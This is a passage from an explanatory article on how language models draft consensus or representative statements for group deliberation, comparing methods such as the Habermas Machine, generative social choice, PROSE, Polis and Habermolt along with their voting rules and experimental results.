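| Model given only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| Model given the statements and voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| Statement picked at random from a wider pool | 0.070 | 0.136 | 0.221 |

With mixed voters, the model wrote statements that almost nobody could block. With conservative voters, its statements on abortion were worse than a random one unless it had descriptions of the voters. A score of 0.278 is what a statement would get if every voter preferred about 28 of the 100 existing statements to it. Chooi and colleagues had expected this mismatch, reasoning that developers train such models to suit the general population. It was much smaller on most other topics, and for healthcare the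 statement the model wrote from the topic alone scored 0.005.

Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped, but on abortion it still did about 80 times worse than the veto rule. The veto rule could correct for a poor fit only because the sample of 20 statements included some that conservative voters liked. If a generator wrote all 20 statements from the topic alone, conservative voters might have to choose among 20 versions of a statement they disliked, and the winner would still count as unblockable relative to that generator's output.

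### Choosing the statement distribution

Since the distribution determines what each group can block, Chooi and colleagues say that the organisers must choose one that is broadly acceptable to the voters. Their suggestions include training a model specifically to be neutral, or using a base model, which has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant, because there is some evidence that base models are more politically moderate. But a politically moderate model might still favour platitudes over specific statements.

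Another option, used in the experiments, is to draw a voter at random and have the model answer from that voter's perspective. This ties how often a proposal appears in the drafts to how many voters want it. If three of five voters want the charge and the model represents them faithfully, about 60 per cent of the drafts will propose it, which is enough for its supporters to block the platitude. But the wording of the prompt can undo this. If an instruction to find common ground leads the model to leave the charge out of half of those drafts, the share falls to 30 per cent and the opponents can block the charge instead.

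Giving every possible statement equal weight can let irrelevant statements outweigh relevant ones. Chooi and colleagues describe 100 voters choosing a number between 0 and 1, of whom 99 care only about 0 and one cares only about 1. Under equal weighting, 0 and 1 have zero weight because there are infinitely many other numbers, which nobody wants. They therefore discuss weighting each statement by how much the voters value it. If just over half the voters, by a margin of ε, then rank a statement first and it has more than half of the total value, it is the only statement that nobody can block.

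This makes the result depend on how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the statements, and strength of feeling is hard to measure. In the earlier five-voter example, three people rated the charge 7 and the platitude 6, while two rated them 2 and 6. If each person's weight is split between the statements in proportion to these ratings, the charge gets 42 per cent, and its supporters can block the platitude. The participants' answers give no reason to label the scale from 1 to 7 rather than from 0 to 6, but with the second labelling the charge gets 39 per cent, and its opponents can block it.

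### Fairness criteria during the writing

Blair and Larson object to considering fairness only after the drafts are finished. They argue that a language model can gain a new form of agenda control when it decides which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, since nobody can inspect how it makes those trade-offs. Their system instead applies a fairness criterion to the choice of each token.

In one version, the result is a lottery over complete statements. The system chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of all participants' expected benefits, called Nash welfare. Suppose three people benefit only from the charge and two only from the platitude, by the same amount. If the charge has probability p, the product is p³(1 − p)², which is highest when p is 0.6, so each side's chance of getting its statement matches its share of the group. A group with 40 per cent of the members could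 not do better by taking 40 per cent of the probability and assigning it as it liked. A lottery with this property for every group is in what Blair and Larson call the ex-ante core.

Extra copies of the platitude make no difference here, because they would only share its 40 per cent. The generator's frequencies therefore lose the influence they have over the proportional veto, but they still affect which statements can enter the lottery. With just two possible tokens at each of 50 steps, there are over a million billion texts, too many to list. Blair and Larson propose restricting the choice to larger blocks of text, which they compare to an election in which not every eligible candidate stands. The guarantee then covers only the remaining texts. Blair and Larson prove that the loss has no upper limit, since the restriction could remove the one statement that everybody values highly.

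In a test on a small artificial example with 81 possible sequences and randomly generated preferences, no group could improve on the lottery. But a real group usually needs a single text, and there is no guarantee for that case. The search on behalf of the least satisfied participant preselects options at every word, because it covers only tokens to which a reference model assigns high probability. In the main experiment, one of the searches covered only two tokens at each step. If "£8" is not one of them, the statement can't include that price, however popular it would have been.

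The sample statements show how far the score can be from agreement. When asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of five participants said yes, and a third thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. On this question, beam search, which develops several partial texts at once, scored best on average for the least satisfied participant. Yet its published statement begins by saying plainly that we are not living in a golden age of democracy, a position at least two participants had rejected.

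On another question, how to improve life in a Kentucky county, the system used 41 people's opinions. Beam search again produced the text with the best score, which called for better housing, transport, mental health services and roads. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine produced a text that named some more concrete measures, including traffic cameras and protection for tenants, and it scored much worse. This was a single run, but it fits the worry that a search for text nobody finds surprising will avoid detail.

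In another comparison of six methods, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each participant. A statement's worst rank from any participant averaged 5.1 for beam search and 5.4 for the Habermas Machine, a small difference. Ordinary preselection from a larger batch did best, with an average of 3.3. It involved writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the highest score for the least satisfied participant.

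## Choosing several statements instead of one

Every method so far produces a single text, which has to suit at least a majority and ideally everyone. An organiser who can publish five statements has an easier job, because each statement only has to suit some of the participants. A set of statements that together represent a population is called a slate.

### Twenty supporters instead of a hundred

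With 100 participants and five places, each statement needs about 20 supporters. In the earlier model, where a participant accepts each commitment with probability 0.8, a statement with three commitments has 51 supporters on average, and one with seven has 21. A statement can therefore contain about three commitments if it needs a majority, about seven if it needs a fifth of the group, and almost none if it needs everyone.

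Suppose 60 of the 100 want the £8 charge, 20 want more buses funded by general taxation, and 20 want no change. Each person rates their own side's statement 7 out of 7, the other two specific statements 1, and the platitude about clean air and fair treatment 5.

| Statement | 20th-highest rating | 51st-highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 charge | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Buses from general taxation | 7 | 1 | 1 |
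| No change | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Platitude | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Choosing the single statement with the highest minimum rating selects the platitude. Ranking statements by their 20th-highest rating instead puts each of the other three above it. The slate can then include three versions of the charge and one statement for each of its rivals.

Platitudes are chosen again when groups are too small to fill a place. Suppose the 40 opponents of the charge split into groups of 15, 15 and 10, each with its own proposal. None of their proposals has the 20 supporters needed for a place, so the platitude takes the last two places. With ten places, a statement would need only 10 supporters, so each of the three groups would get a specific statement, and the platitude would get one place for the ten people left over. Whoever sets the number of places therefore decides how small a group can be and still get a specific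 statement.

### Predicting ratings and writing statements

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe how to build a slate when the options include every statement that anyone could write. Their process relies on two kinds of request to a language model, which they call queries:

- The prediction query takes one participant and one statement, and returns the rating that the participant would give it.
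- The writing query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

If r is the size of the whole group, the writing query looks for the statement that its least satisfied member likes best. If r is 1, it can write something that delights one person and nobody else. For 100 participants and five places, the process sets r at 20 and works like this:

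1. The writing query finds the statement with the best 20th-highest rating among the participants who don't yet have a statement, and the process adds it to the slate.
2. The prediction query estimates how each of those participants would rate it.
3. The process assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
4. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

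Only 20 people remain in the last round, so their 20th-highest rating is also their lowest. The fifth statement therefore has to satisfy all of them, although they may have little in common except that the earlier statements suited other people better. This makes it the statement most likely to be a platitude.

### What the slate guarantees

Fish and colleagues prove that with perfect queries, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If all members of a group of at least 20 participants would rate the same statement at, say, 6 or higher, then at least one member is assigned a statement that that member rates at 6 or higher. The same is true for every other rating level. "Balanced" means that each statement represents the same number of people, so a small group can't take up most of the slate.

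The proof starts with the first member of such a group to receive a statement. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so the writing query could have returned the statement they all rate at 6 or higher. The statement it did return must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 6, so all 20 people assigned to it, including this member, rate it at 6 or higher.

This guarantee holds against every possible statement, including those nobody has written, so a statement that 20 people would love counts even if the model would almost never write it. A vote on a menu can only pick the best option on it, and the proportional veto core that Chooi and colleagues use for single statements depends on how often the model writes each alternative.

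The guarantee protects only one member of the group, so the other 19 may still have statements they dislike. A stronger guarantee would require that no 20 people all prefer some other statement to the ones they have. Fish and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible, because preferences can run in a circle, as they did with the toll, the diesel ban and the buses.

The condition also counts only the statement assigned to each person, which can keep platitudes off the slate. Suppose two people share a slate with two places. Each has a specific statement worth 3 to them and nothing to the other, and two vague statements are each worth 2 to both people. If people add up the value of everything on the slate, the vague pair gives each person 4 and the specific pair gives each person 3. If only their assigned statement counts, the specific pair gives each person 3 and the vague pair gives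 each person 2. Fish and colleagues counted only the assigned statement because they thought that adding up the values would produce "slates of vague, inoffensive statements".

### A search that participants cannot check

A participant can check the prediction query by rating a statement and comparing that rating with the predicted one. Nobody can check the writing query this way, because that would require comparing its answer with every statement the model did not write. Agenda-setting power has therefore moved from choosing the menu to searching for statements. If the model never generates a statement proposing the £8 charge, the participants see five reasonable statements and have no sign that a better one is missing.

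In practice the search is quite small. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, and found that a single prompt did not work, partly because the statements barely changed with r. So they used a clustering algorithm to find people with similar views and had the model write a statement for each cluster. In their trial, the first round produced nine new drafts and the last produced five, so there were at most 35 drafts for five places. The process could reuse drafts that earlier rounds had passed over. They then used the prediction query to pick the best draft in each round, which makes this step a form of preselection by predicted approval.

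Blair and Larson point out that the writing prompt is designed to satisfy the least satisfied person. It covers only the people in one cluster, but the model must leave out anything on which they fundamentally disagree, so a statement can be more specific when those people are more alike. Fish and colleagues added some clusters of only five or ten people because they expected these to produce more specific statements. They also built a filter to remove drafts that took no position, after early tests produced remarks that abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic. The filter removed no drafts in the trial itself.

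Even a model that writes perfectly can fail if it can process too few people's opinions at once. With 100 participants and five statements to choose, no process can guarantee balanced justified representation if the writing query handles at most 16 people at a time. In the proof, all 100 people like one particular statement, but every set of 16 also has a statement that only they like. The query can keep returning these narrow statements. Five of them satisfy at most 80 people, so at least 20 people like none of them, even though one statement would have satisfied everyone.

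Fish and colleagues call such cases contrived. They show that if people's opinions have enough structure, the query can work from a random sample whose size does not grow with the population.

For important decisions, they suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a breach of the guarantee. If someone had written down the £8 charge and at least 20 people strongly preferred it, the vote could expose the omission, but a good statement that neither the model nor any participant had thought of would go undetected.

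### A trial on abortion policy

For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes answering, whereas the 2022 experiments by Bakker and colleagues limited writing to five minutes. They also rated five example statements on a seven-point scale. When the researchers hid one of those ratings, the prediction query was off by an average of 0.93 points. It put 86.7 per cent of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

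A new sample of 100 people then rated the finished slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that produced the highest average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". But GPT-4o did nearly as well when the researchers gave it all the survey responses and asked for five statements. In that case, 78 people chose the top two categories and three gave a rating below "well". Much of the success may therefore come from having five statements, whichever method produces them.

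The wording of the question also favored specific statements, because people said how well a statement captured their viewpoint. With the Habermas Machine, people say how much they agree with a statement, and someone can agree completely with a platitude that captures very little of what they think.

Three of the five statements said, in very similar words, that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. A fourth said it should be illegal in most cases. The fifth, which the model wrote in the last round, supported legal abortion when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest, but did not say what the law should be otherwise. One slate proves little, but given how the algorithm works, we would expect some vagueness in the last statement.

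About eight of the original participants had preferred an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. Eight people were too few to get one of the five places on the slate, and none of the five statements proposed such a limit.

### Imperfect queries and a limit on words

In a follow-up that shares the main title *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee remains when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are wrong by at most one rating level, and the statements it writes always have at least 80 per cent as many supporters as the best possible one. The guarantee then covers groups of 25 instead of 20, and it rules out an alternative only if it is more than two levels better than what every member of the group has. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this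 two-level loss.

People can use the process without knowing how large the errors are. But nobody can tell whether the 80 per cent figure is right for a real model, because that would require knowing the best possible statement.

They also replace the fixed number of places with a limit on the total number of words, which participants share equally. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a 10-word statement needs five supporters and a 30-word statement needs 15. Adding detail therefore requires more supporters, which it did not when every statement took up one place. The process first looks for statements that people would rate very highly, then gradually accepts lower ratings. It adds a statement whenever its supporters can cover its length with their shares of words.

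Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on two sets of 80 patient reviews, one for a contraceptive and one for a weight-loss drug. They also used comments from Polis, a platform where people post short comments and vote on them, in which 41 people discussed improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives each method's average score on a scale from 1 to 6, with the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that would break the guarantee in brackets.

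| Method | Contraceptive, all ratings equally common | Contraceptive, mostly extreme or middling ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
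| One prompt with all the opinions | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average in every column, but for the weight-loss drug, its lead over a model that had seen none of the reviews narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A score of 3 meant a statement captured most of the details of someone's opinion, with some omissions or contradictions, so there was room for improvement.

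No patient or resident rated any of these slates. GPT-4o produced the scores, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used to choose statements. In a separate check on 51 Polis users, both prompts gave higher average scores to comments the user had voted for than to those they had voted against in 84 per cent of cases. That is decent evidence that the model can distinguish support from opposition, but weaker evidence of whether people would find a slate vague.

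A wider search would also require more computation. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which also aims at representative slates, notes that the writing query takes many calls to a language model. PROSE processed 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens per slate.

### Asking for detail

While building PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tended to give short, generic statements higher ratings. They therefore had the model score each statement twice from 1 to 6, once for how far the participant would agree with it and once for how much of the participant's own detail it contained. The final score is

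agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5.

A platitude with full agreement and the lowest specificity scores 6 − 1 = 5. A fully detailed statement has no deduction, so it beats the platitude if its agreement score is above 5. The designers choose the size of the deduction. If they doubled it, the platitude would score 4, and the detailed statement could win with any agreement score above 4. The participants' opinions can't determine the right deduction, because it depends on a judgment about how much agreement is worth giving up for detail.

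The writing prompt also steers the model toward specific statements. It requires "a single, clear stance" and a "VERY HIGH" level of detail, and it forbids lists of different viewpoints. The designers also set minimum lengths of 10 words for the drug reviews and 8 for Bowling Green, but dropped these minimums in the final stage. They thus corrected for vagueness by hand and did not rely on proportional representation to produce specific statements.

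The correction only partly worked. The Bowling Green slate has 19 statements, including a call for traffic cameras and another for countywide high-speed internet as a public utility. These are more specific than the general call for better services that Blair and Larson's search produced for a Kentucky county. But another statement on the slate is little more than an urgent call for better traffic flow, and six of the 19 are about traffic.

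Boehmer and colleagues trace this repetition to the order in which PROSE adds statements. A short statement may match a few people's views almost perfectly, so PROSE adds it early and stops counting those people when it chooses later statements. A longer statement that would have suited them and several others then has too few supporters left for its length, even after PROSE starts accepting lower ratings. The selection order can therefore work against detailed statements even when the prompt calls for them.

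### When the group needs one answer

A slate with three statements for a charge and two against it describes the disagreement accurately, but a city council cannot both introduce the charge and leave the roads as they are, so someone still has to settle it. This is a serious objection to choosing several statements if the group is supposed to make a decision.

Other tasks need only an accurate description of people's views. Councillors drafting a transport plan may want to know what residents think and roughly how many hold each view, and a slate of statements shows both. A slate also makes it harder to present a majority's position as everyone's. Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

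Organisers who need a single statement could put the slate to a final vote, but the result would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose 100 people vote on the abortion slate and each chooses their assigned statement. Under first-past-the-post voting, all five statements tie with 20 votes each, although 60 people chose one of the three that support legal abortion. With one extra vote, the statement that would ban abortion in most cases could win.

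Under the Schulze method, one of the three similar statements wins if those 60 people rank all three above the other two. The remaining 40 can influence which of the three wins, but not the policy, even though proportional representation gave them two places on the ballot.

A slate can also leave out a good compromise, whereas the menus in earlier sections risked leaving out specific statements. Suppose five groups of 20 people each want a different transport policy, and everyone ranks the same compromise second. The five policies fill the slate, although the compromise would beat any of them by 80 votes to 20.

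The organisers could reduce this risk by adding a sixth statement, written for everyone. The compromise would then win the vote among the five equal groups. But in the first example, where 60 of the 100 people want the £8 charge and the sixth statement is the platitude, the charge would win by 60 to 40.

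## Letting participants write, criticise and reject statements

A slate gives more people a statement they support, but the model still writes every statement on it. Organisers can give participants more influence over the options by letting them criticise drafts, write their own statements, check how a model has reworded them, or reject the whole slate.

### Criticising the winner

In the Habermas Machine's second round, participants criticise the winning statement before the generator revises it. They can object, for example, that it doesn't say whether the city should charge drivers, or how much. This is the main chance for participants to ask again for a proposal that was left out of the first statements put to a vote.

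Tessler and colleagues tested this step in three samples with 1,692 participants in total. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of cases. But they might have preferred it only because they saw it later, after putting in more work. To check this, Tessler and colleagues ran a control with another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote criticisms, then ranked statements from a version of the machine that had been given the criticisms and from one that had not.

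The groups ranked the statements based on the criticisms higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the criticisms seems to matter. If the reported effect of 0.34 is on the log-odds scale, which the article uses for similar results, people would choose the statement based on the criticisms about 58 per cent of the time. Criticism may then explain only part of the two-thirds preference in the main experiments, although the two comparisons are not identical.

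The team also used each text's position on a line from "disagree" to "agree" to estimate how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group was in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29, and the revised ones gave them 0.36.

If the majority is at 1 on the line and the minority at −1, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28, a third closer to the midpoint. A statement about the charge could move that far by adding a commitment, such as an exemption for people who work at night, or by removing one, such as by saying that the city should "consider" a charge. The figures are good evidence that dissenters influence the revised text, but they don't measure whether it becomes more specific.

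Participants also cannot make the model use a criticism. Data from another system show how selective a model can be. In February 2026, the social network X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its language model, Grok, drafts a fact-checking note on a post that may be misleading. Volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok can then rewrite it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and estimated how often the model used each kind of suggestion. Four kinds show the range:

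| Suggestion | Share of all suggestions | How often the model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the note's sources | 7.3% | 37.7% |
| Editing | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| Objection to the use of AI | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Value judgment | 6.7% | 1.2% |

A fact-checking note should probably leave out most value judgments, so the last row may show the system working properly. But in a discussion about a road charge, many of the criticisms would be value judgments. The Habermas Machine has different instructions, and the rising weight of minority opinions suggests that it does respond to them. Organisers would still need to check which criticisms it uses, because an average over many groups could hide a kind of criticism that the model nearly always ignores.

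De and colleagues used language models both to sort the suggestions and to judge whether the revised notes reflected them, so the percentages are approximate. They also found that the notes' helpfulness improved more when the model used a suggestion that disputed the main claim. This is mildly encouraging for participants who want to change what a statement proposes rather than its wording.

### Voting on what participants wrote

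People on Polis vote on each other's comments, so they can vote on the £8 charge as soon as one person types it, without a model having to write it first.

The platform then groups participants who vote alike. As *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains, the platform arranges the votes in a table of participants and comments. It uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of difference in data, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. The platform can report which comments separate the groups and which have support in all of them.

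Suppose a consultation has two groups, one of 60 people and one of 40. In the first group 90 per cent support the charge, and in the second 20 per cent do, while 95 per cent of both groups support the statement "Our city needs clean air". Polis would report clean air as a point of consensus and the charge as a point of division, although 62 of the 100 people support the charge. The platitude is still presented as the common ground, even though participants wrote both comments. However, the charge stays in the results with its votes, whereas nobody sees a draft that preselection discards.

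*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project led by the policy institute Chatham House and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. The Recursive Public team thought that too much emphasis on consensus could conceal the variety of opinions, so they used language models to group related statements by theme and displayed them all in a coloured diagram, without highlighting the popular ones.

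Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that governments have used the Polis platform in local and national decisions and that it has directly affected legislation. The researchers all belong to the organisations behind the platform, and an effect on legislation doesn't show whether specific comments did well. Polis produces a map of opinion, so a group that needs one agreed text still has to write it.

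### Human statements against the model's

A statement can reach the ballot and still lose. The main argument for letting a model write statements, given in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), is that voting can only measure support for the listed options, while a model can use people's contributions to write something more widely acceptable than any of them.

The 2022 experiments by Bakker and colleagues support this argument. Participants rated their favourite statement from the model above their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared average ratings instead, the model's statements scored higher 78 per cent of the time. The model's advantage is smaller for favourites because an average includes opinions the participant disagrees with, which a voter can ignore.

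The comparison between participants' opinions and the model's statements was uneven, because participants had not written their opinions to win agreement, while each model statement was the best of 16 drafts. The human mediators in the 2024 study did try to win agreement, and participants preferred their statements 44 per cent of the time. If each member of a group of five independently had a 44 per cent chance of preferring the human statement, a majority would prefer it in 39 per cent of groups. Guaranteeing one human statement a place among the options could therefore change the winner quite often.

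That place would have to bypass preselection. Otherwise, a reward model that scores the charge too low could remove it, no matter who wrote it. Open entry would also let participants change the winner by adding a statement that loses, as the toll's supporter could do with the diesel ban.

Having people vote on each other's own words may also do less to bring them together. Tessler and colleagues had 372 people rate each other's opinions instead of group statements, and the groups were no more united afterwards. In groups that used the Habermas Machine, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a position grew by about eight percentage points, so members had moved closer together. This difference matters more when the aim is to unite a group than when it is to find out what its members already want.

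People and models already compete on X's Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models should write notes but only people should rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which human contributors still decide which notes appear, whether a person or a model proposed them.

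The results so far do not clearly favour human or model notes. In the field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 18 per cent of human notes and 13 per cent of model notes reached "helpful" status, but the model's notes were at a disadvantage because they came later and had fewer ratings. In a different sample, De and colleagues found that AI notes did better, at 14.1 per cent against 9.0 per cent for human notes. In the field test, 1.1 per cent of model notes were rated "not helpful", compared with 4.1 per cent of human notes. The model notes may have been more careful or less provocative, or too few people may have rated them.

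### Statements from a personal AI representative

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that lets people take part in discussions without writing anything for each one. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, give an opinion on the user's behalf, and propose a group statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze method.

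A user who wants the £8 charge can therefore have their agent propose it. Discussions stay open, so other agents may already have ranked the existing statements. The platform puts a new statement in the middle of each of those rankings until the agent reconsiders it. If most agents have the leading platitude near the top, the charge starts below it and can't overtake it until a majority of agents have moved the charge up.

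To see what kind of statement wins, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one in ten discussions. Two language models acted as judges. They estimated how often the users' agents would prefer each statement to one written from a single ordinary prompt, and scored how actionable it was from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means a direction without details, while 4 means that the statement names who must do what and sets at least one binding condition. These are the results for four of the methods, with the GPT-5.4 mini judge first and the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge second:

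| Method | Preferred to the ordinary prompt | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own vote | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One ordinary prompt | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One prompt asking for a specific position | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Agents rank proposals based on each user's own view | 20%, 37% | 1.8, 1.5 |

Habermolt's winning statements were the most representative but contained few details, even though the agents had instructions to make specific proposals and give vague statements a low rank. Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness trades off against detail, because a statement that every agent recognises has to stay close to what the agents already share, which pushes it towards generic language.

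The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 mini rated statements from the specific prompt as much less representative than those from the ordinary prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as far more representative, and nearly as representative as Habermolt's winners. No users rated the statements, so the experiment does not establish how much support a group would lose by being specific.

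The last row suggests that more varied proposals may not solve the problem. In this test, each agent had instructions to start from its user's own concerns and not to look for bland common ground. The proposals were two to three times as varied as usual, but the winner was no more actionable than Habermolt's and much less representative.

The agents also may not represent their users' views well. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, although there were only 33 of these. Users can edit anything their agent submits, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion.

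### Rewording statements with each side's approval

In 2024, Konya and colleagues ran a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations, using Remesh, the platform described earlier. They selected participants' answers by bridging-based ranking, a family of methods that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. A GPT-4 model then wrote a short statement for each distinct idea, with instructions to keep participants' words and phrases. Language experts compared the statements with the original answers, and representatives of each side asked for changes until they considered the statements fair. In the final vote, all participants rated and ranked every statement, so none of the votes were predicted.

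Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first went through the process separately, then together. Between rounds, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results. One statement from the Israeli Jewish round was that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 crossed a red line. Some people worried that this would stop anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. The group agreed that "justifying" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable. An agreement rating could not have revealed this ambiguity, because two people can agree with the same sentence but understand it differently.

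The joint round produced the five messages to residents described earlier and five demands to world leaders. For each demand, the table gives the lowest agreement in any of the three groups, the rank under instant-runoff voting, and the main questions it leaves open.

| Demand | Lowest agreement | Rank | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 | The terms, and which comes first |
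| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 | What recognition would involve |
| International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 | Who pays, how much, and what the solution is |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 4 | Which organisations, and with what powers |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 | Its members, budget and authority |

The ceasefire demand is the most specific because it calls for two definite actions straight away. Someone who wanted the war to continue until one side won would reject it. The fund and the coalition are real proposals, but governments could accept both in principle and still disagree about almost everything in them. These participants could easily support including civil society because they came from it themselves. On Agora's scale from 0 to 3, the ceasefire would probably score 2 and most of the others 1.

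The final ranking put the ceasefire clearly ahead of the other demands. It averaged 0.88, and no other demand scored above 0.33, under a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. That average means that between about 76 and 85 per cent put the ceasefire first, with each group counting equally. The agreement ratings barely separated the demands, since with about 120 participants in three groups, one person can move a group's figure by a couple of points. When the demands were ordered by their lowest agreement in any group, the ceasefire came fourth, so a menu of the top three would have left it out.

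Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on signals of agreement may favour bland statements and miss common ground concrete enough for something like a peace agreement. They suggest measuring concreteness as well. Several things may have helped specific demands survive here. For the joint round, the model was instructed to write statements that were concise but not vague. The organisers had also chosen topics on which ALLMEP could act through its contacts with governments and the media. And the participants were all peacebuilders, who probably agreed on more than the general public would. Without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell how much each factor mattered.

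The reviews covered the questions, the wording of the statements and the final results. Konya and colleagues do not list a review of the bridging-based ranking, which determined the answers the model would work from. They also published only selected results, partly to avoid inflaming the conflict, so outsiders can't see which answers the ranking excluded. Each side could object if the model reworded an answer poorly, but the model wrote no statements from answers that scored too low, so the participants who gave those answers had no wording to object to.

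### Voting for "none of these"

If the Habermas Machine's ballot included "none of these", that option would win under the Schulze method whenever a majority ranked it above every statement. Organisers would then learn that the group disliked all the statements, instead of publishing the one it disliked least.

A "none of these" option would let a group reject a platitude if most members would rather publish nothing. But people who agree that the city needs clean air may well prefer a platitude to no statement, even if they would have liked the £8 charge more. If none of the statements proposes the charge, they will rank the platitude above "none of these", and it will win as before.

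Requiring more votes for a statement to beat "none of these" would not help. Suppose the charge is one of the options, three of five participants prefer it to no statement, and all five prefer the platitude to no statement. If a statement needed four votes, the charge would be excluded and the platitude would remain.

| Votes needed to beat "none of these" | £8 charge | Platitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Passes | Passes |
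| 4 of 5 | Fails | Passes |
| 5 of 5 | Fails | Passes |

A higher threshold protects people who oppose the charge, which may be justified, but it removes the specific statement first. The "None of these" option helps participants reject unpopular statements, but it does little to keep out platitudes because they are rarely unpopular.

The option becomes more useful if rejecting the menu leads to new drafts. Suppose a participant values the charge at 7, the platitude at 6 and no statement at 1, and expects the charge to win if it appears. If the new menu has a 20 per cent chance of including the charge and the group otherwise ends up with the platitude, rejecting the first menu is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.2. That is only 0.2 more than accepting the platitude, which may not justify another 15 minutes. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the group ends up with nothing, leaving 75 per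 cent for the platitude, the value falls to 5.95 and accepting is better. People will therefore reject a tolerable platitude only if they think a better statement is likely to appear.

A vote for "none of these" also doesn't show why someone rejected the statements. One person may want a price, another may object to any charge, and a third may dislike the wording. The generator would also need written criticisms, or the next set of statements could fail in the same way.

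The published descriptions of the Habermas Machine and Habermolt do not mention a "none of these" option. In the peacebuilders' process, participants could disagree with every statement, but Konya and colleagues do not report a minimum level of agreement that a statement needed in the final vote.

X's Collaborative Notes come closer. A note appears on a post only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful, so a rejected draft leaves the post without a note. If raters find a draft unhelpful, the model tries again using their suggestions. De and colleagues found that the final versions scored significantly better than the first drafts, so rejecting and rewriting a draft can improve it. Yet only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status.

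Much of the problem was a lack of raters. Half of the notes had five raters or fewer, even counting all versions, and the system needs at least five ratings to score a note. When a note had a second version, only 41 per cent of the people who had rated the first also rated the second. The new version therefore often had to satisfy people who had not asked for the changes. It would be easier to have the same people rate both versions in a small live session. The Habermas Machine already collects criticisms after its first vote and writes new drafts from them, so that vote could include "none of these" without requiring another round.

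## Who effectively chooses the outcome

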